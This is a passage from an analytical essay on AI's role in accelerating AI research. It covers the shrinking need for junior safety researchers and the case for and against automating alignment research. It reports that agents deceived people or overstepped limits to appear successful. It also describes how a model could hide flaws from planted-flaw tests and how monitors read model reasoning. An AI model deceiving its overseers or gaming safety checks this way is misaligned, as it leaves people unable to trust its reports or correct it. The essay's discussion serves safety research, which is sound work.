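A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed in that month, but the setting probably matters too, because a lab has reason to be careful about reporting acceleration in a safety report and to sound impressive in an interview.

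### Whether safety research gains as much

Almost all of this evidence is about software or making models more capable, and safety research may gain less. METR assessed the most advanced internal models at four companies in early 2026. It found that agents could finish projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, as in finding security flaws or making code run faster. They did much worse at work that required strategic judgement or predicting what an adversary would do.

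Some safety work is easy for an AI agent to check. An attack on a safeguard either works or doesn't, so an agent can try thousands of variations without help. It is harder to check whether a test would fool a deceptive model, so an agent would need more help designing one. If AI could do 90% of capabilities research and only 60% of safety research, each ten times as fast, capabilities research would run 5.3 times as fast overall and safety research 2.2 times. Safety research would then fall further behind, even if headcount in both fields stayed the same.

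Access to computing power could widen the gap. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped that part midway. So there is no outside estimate of the share Anthropic's safety researchers get. That share matters more as agents take over the coding, leaving experiments as the slow part.

### Fewer junior posts, more judgement

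In late 2025, the employers MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They expected to put more weight on research taste, strategic judgement, dealing with people and the ability to direct AI systems. Some teams at frontier AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years.

AI makes junior researchers less valuable to employers relative to senior ones. Suppose a senior researcher can hand a routine experiment either to a junior, who needs three hours of instructions and corrections, or to an AI agent, which needs one. Before agents, the junior was the only choice. Now choosing the junior takes two more hours of the senior's time, and the employer must also pay a salary, for the same experiment. A junior who can decide which experiment to run next is still worth hiring, but few people can do that at the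 start of their careers.

There is some evidence against the claim that seniors get more out of the tools. DX, which sells software for measuring engineers' productivity, found in its *AI Impact Report* (2026) that junior engineers who used AI every day saved 4.9 hours a week, compared with 4.8 for the most senior ones. This doesn't contradict MATS's interviewees, who complained about the quality of juniors' AI-assisted code, not how quickly they wrote it. Saving 4.9 hours in a 40-hour week is also a speedup of only about 1.14 times, far below the multiples in Anthropic's surveys.

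Other software teams already seem to be struggling to check the quality of their work. O'Reilly cites data showing that the share of software builds that succeed fell to 70.8%, a five-year low, while the amount of code rose. It also describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but when carrying out the work, people whose skills were far from the subject did 13% worse than experts. A newcomer to AI safety may similarly use AI to produce a convincing research plan and then fail to notice when the experiment goes wrong.

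This gives employers a reason to keep asking for experience. It also suggests that agents will do little to relieve the shortage of senior researchers for now, since someone still has to notice the agents' mistakes.

### Where the next senior researchers would come from

Cutting junior posts saves money now but causes a shortage of seniors later, and the delay makes this easy to miss. In the earlier example of 100 seniors who each supervise three juniors for four years, if employers stopped hiring juniors, the number of seniors would still rise for four years, to about 169, as the juniors already in training finished. It would then fall by 10% a year, to about 90 ten years after hiring stopped.

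No single employer has much reason to prevent this, because one that pays to train and supervise a junior for four years may then lose that person to a frontier lab. Funders have more reason to, since they benefit from a larger supply of senior staff wherever those people work.

The counterargument is that AI can also make training faster. If AI cut a typical project from six months to two, a junior would see the results of 24 projects in four years instead of eight projects, and might develop research taste sooner. In the earlier model, halving the time it takes to become senior makes up for halving the number of juniors. An AI agent can also explain an unfamiliar codebase at any hour without taking up a supervisor's time.

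But seeing 24 results teaches little to someone who let an agent make all the decisions.

Even experienced engineers at Anthropic worried about losing skills they no longer used, and several deliberately practised without Claude, according to *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025). Junior engineers who rely on AI may never acquire those skills.

Much therefore depends on what juniors do with the tools. Checking could be good training. A junior who reads the 300 random transcripts, writes down what looks wrong and compares notes with a senior learns to recognise a bad result. The employer needs somebody to read the transcripts anyway.

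AI may be able to do senior researchers' work before a junior hired today could, which would make the junior's training unnecessary. Training people the field doesn't need would still be the smaller mistake, because it would waste only some salaries and supervision. If the field stops training juniors and AI judgement turns out to be unreliable, it will need about four years to train the people it lacks.

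### Handing safety research over to AI

People in the field disagree much more sharply about how far to rely on AI for the research itself. Jan Leike made an early case for it in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He argued that humans need to build only one system that is good enough at alignment research and safe enough to use, rather than work out how to align every future system. That system can then help to align its more capable successors. His argument depends on research being easier to check than to produce. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike later helped to lead, set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability.

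In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that safety would be much harder to achieve without automating this research, because human researchers may be far too slow. Carlsmith separates empirical research, where experiments provide a check, from conceptual research, where people have to judge arguments directly. Empirical work should be easier to hand over to AI systems safely, and progress on it could make it safer to automate conceptual work later.

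Anthropic's measurements strengthen the argument about speed. If AI is already making models improve almost twice as fast, safety researchers who refused to use it would have about half as much time to prepare for each new level of capability.

There is also an argument for starting early, while the models are still fairly easy to monitor. METR found that the most advanced models in early 2026 had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a monitor could read their reasoning. These models could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation inside a company, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected these findings to become less reassuring within months.

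The main objection is that errors in the research could pass from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a company uses its current model to design the tests for the next one. If the tests miss a serious flaw, the company releases the flawed model internally and uses it to design the following round of tests. If each generation's tests have a 5% chance of missing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one miss over five generations is 23%. A flawed model might also make later tests worse.

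Copies of the same model can miss the same flaws even when no error is deliberate. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. Two copies probably have the same blind spots, so together they might still miss close to 10%. Adding more copies would make the review look more thorough without improving it much.

Deliberate deception is worse than accidental error, because a model could choose the mistakes that people are least likely to find. METR reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. But cheating to look successful is already a serious problem in research, where a false success can be hard to tell from a real one.

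The idea that checking is easier than producing holds much better for some results than for others. If an untrusted model finds an input that defeats a safeguard, a person can test that input, but there is no similarly direct way to check the model's report that it looked for such inputs and found none. A company can partly address this by planting known flaws and counting how many the model reports. If it reports 18 of 20, it probably misses around a tenth of similar flaws, though it may miss many more of other kinds. A model that recognises the planted flaws as a test could also report all of them and leave out any others it finds.

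The case for delegating safety work to AI systems early is therefore strongest for searching for flaws, writing experimental code and repeating other people's experiments, and weakest for deciding that a new model is safe. Few critics would object to an agent that finds bugs, and Carlsmith's and Leike's arguments don't require anyone to start by delegating the decision about whether a model is safe.

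It may be hard in practice to have AI agents run the experiments and people judge the results. If agents produce 50 results a month and a team has time to check ten, the team can ignore the other 40, trust them unchecked or ask another AI system to check them. A team racing a competitor will be tempted by the last two options. With more people who can judge research, the team could check more of the results itself, so handing over the experiments could increase demand for senior researchers while reducing demand for junior ones.
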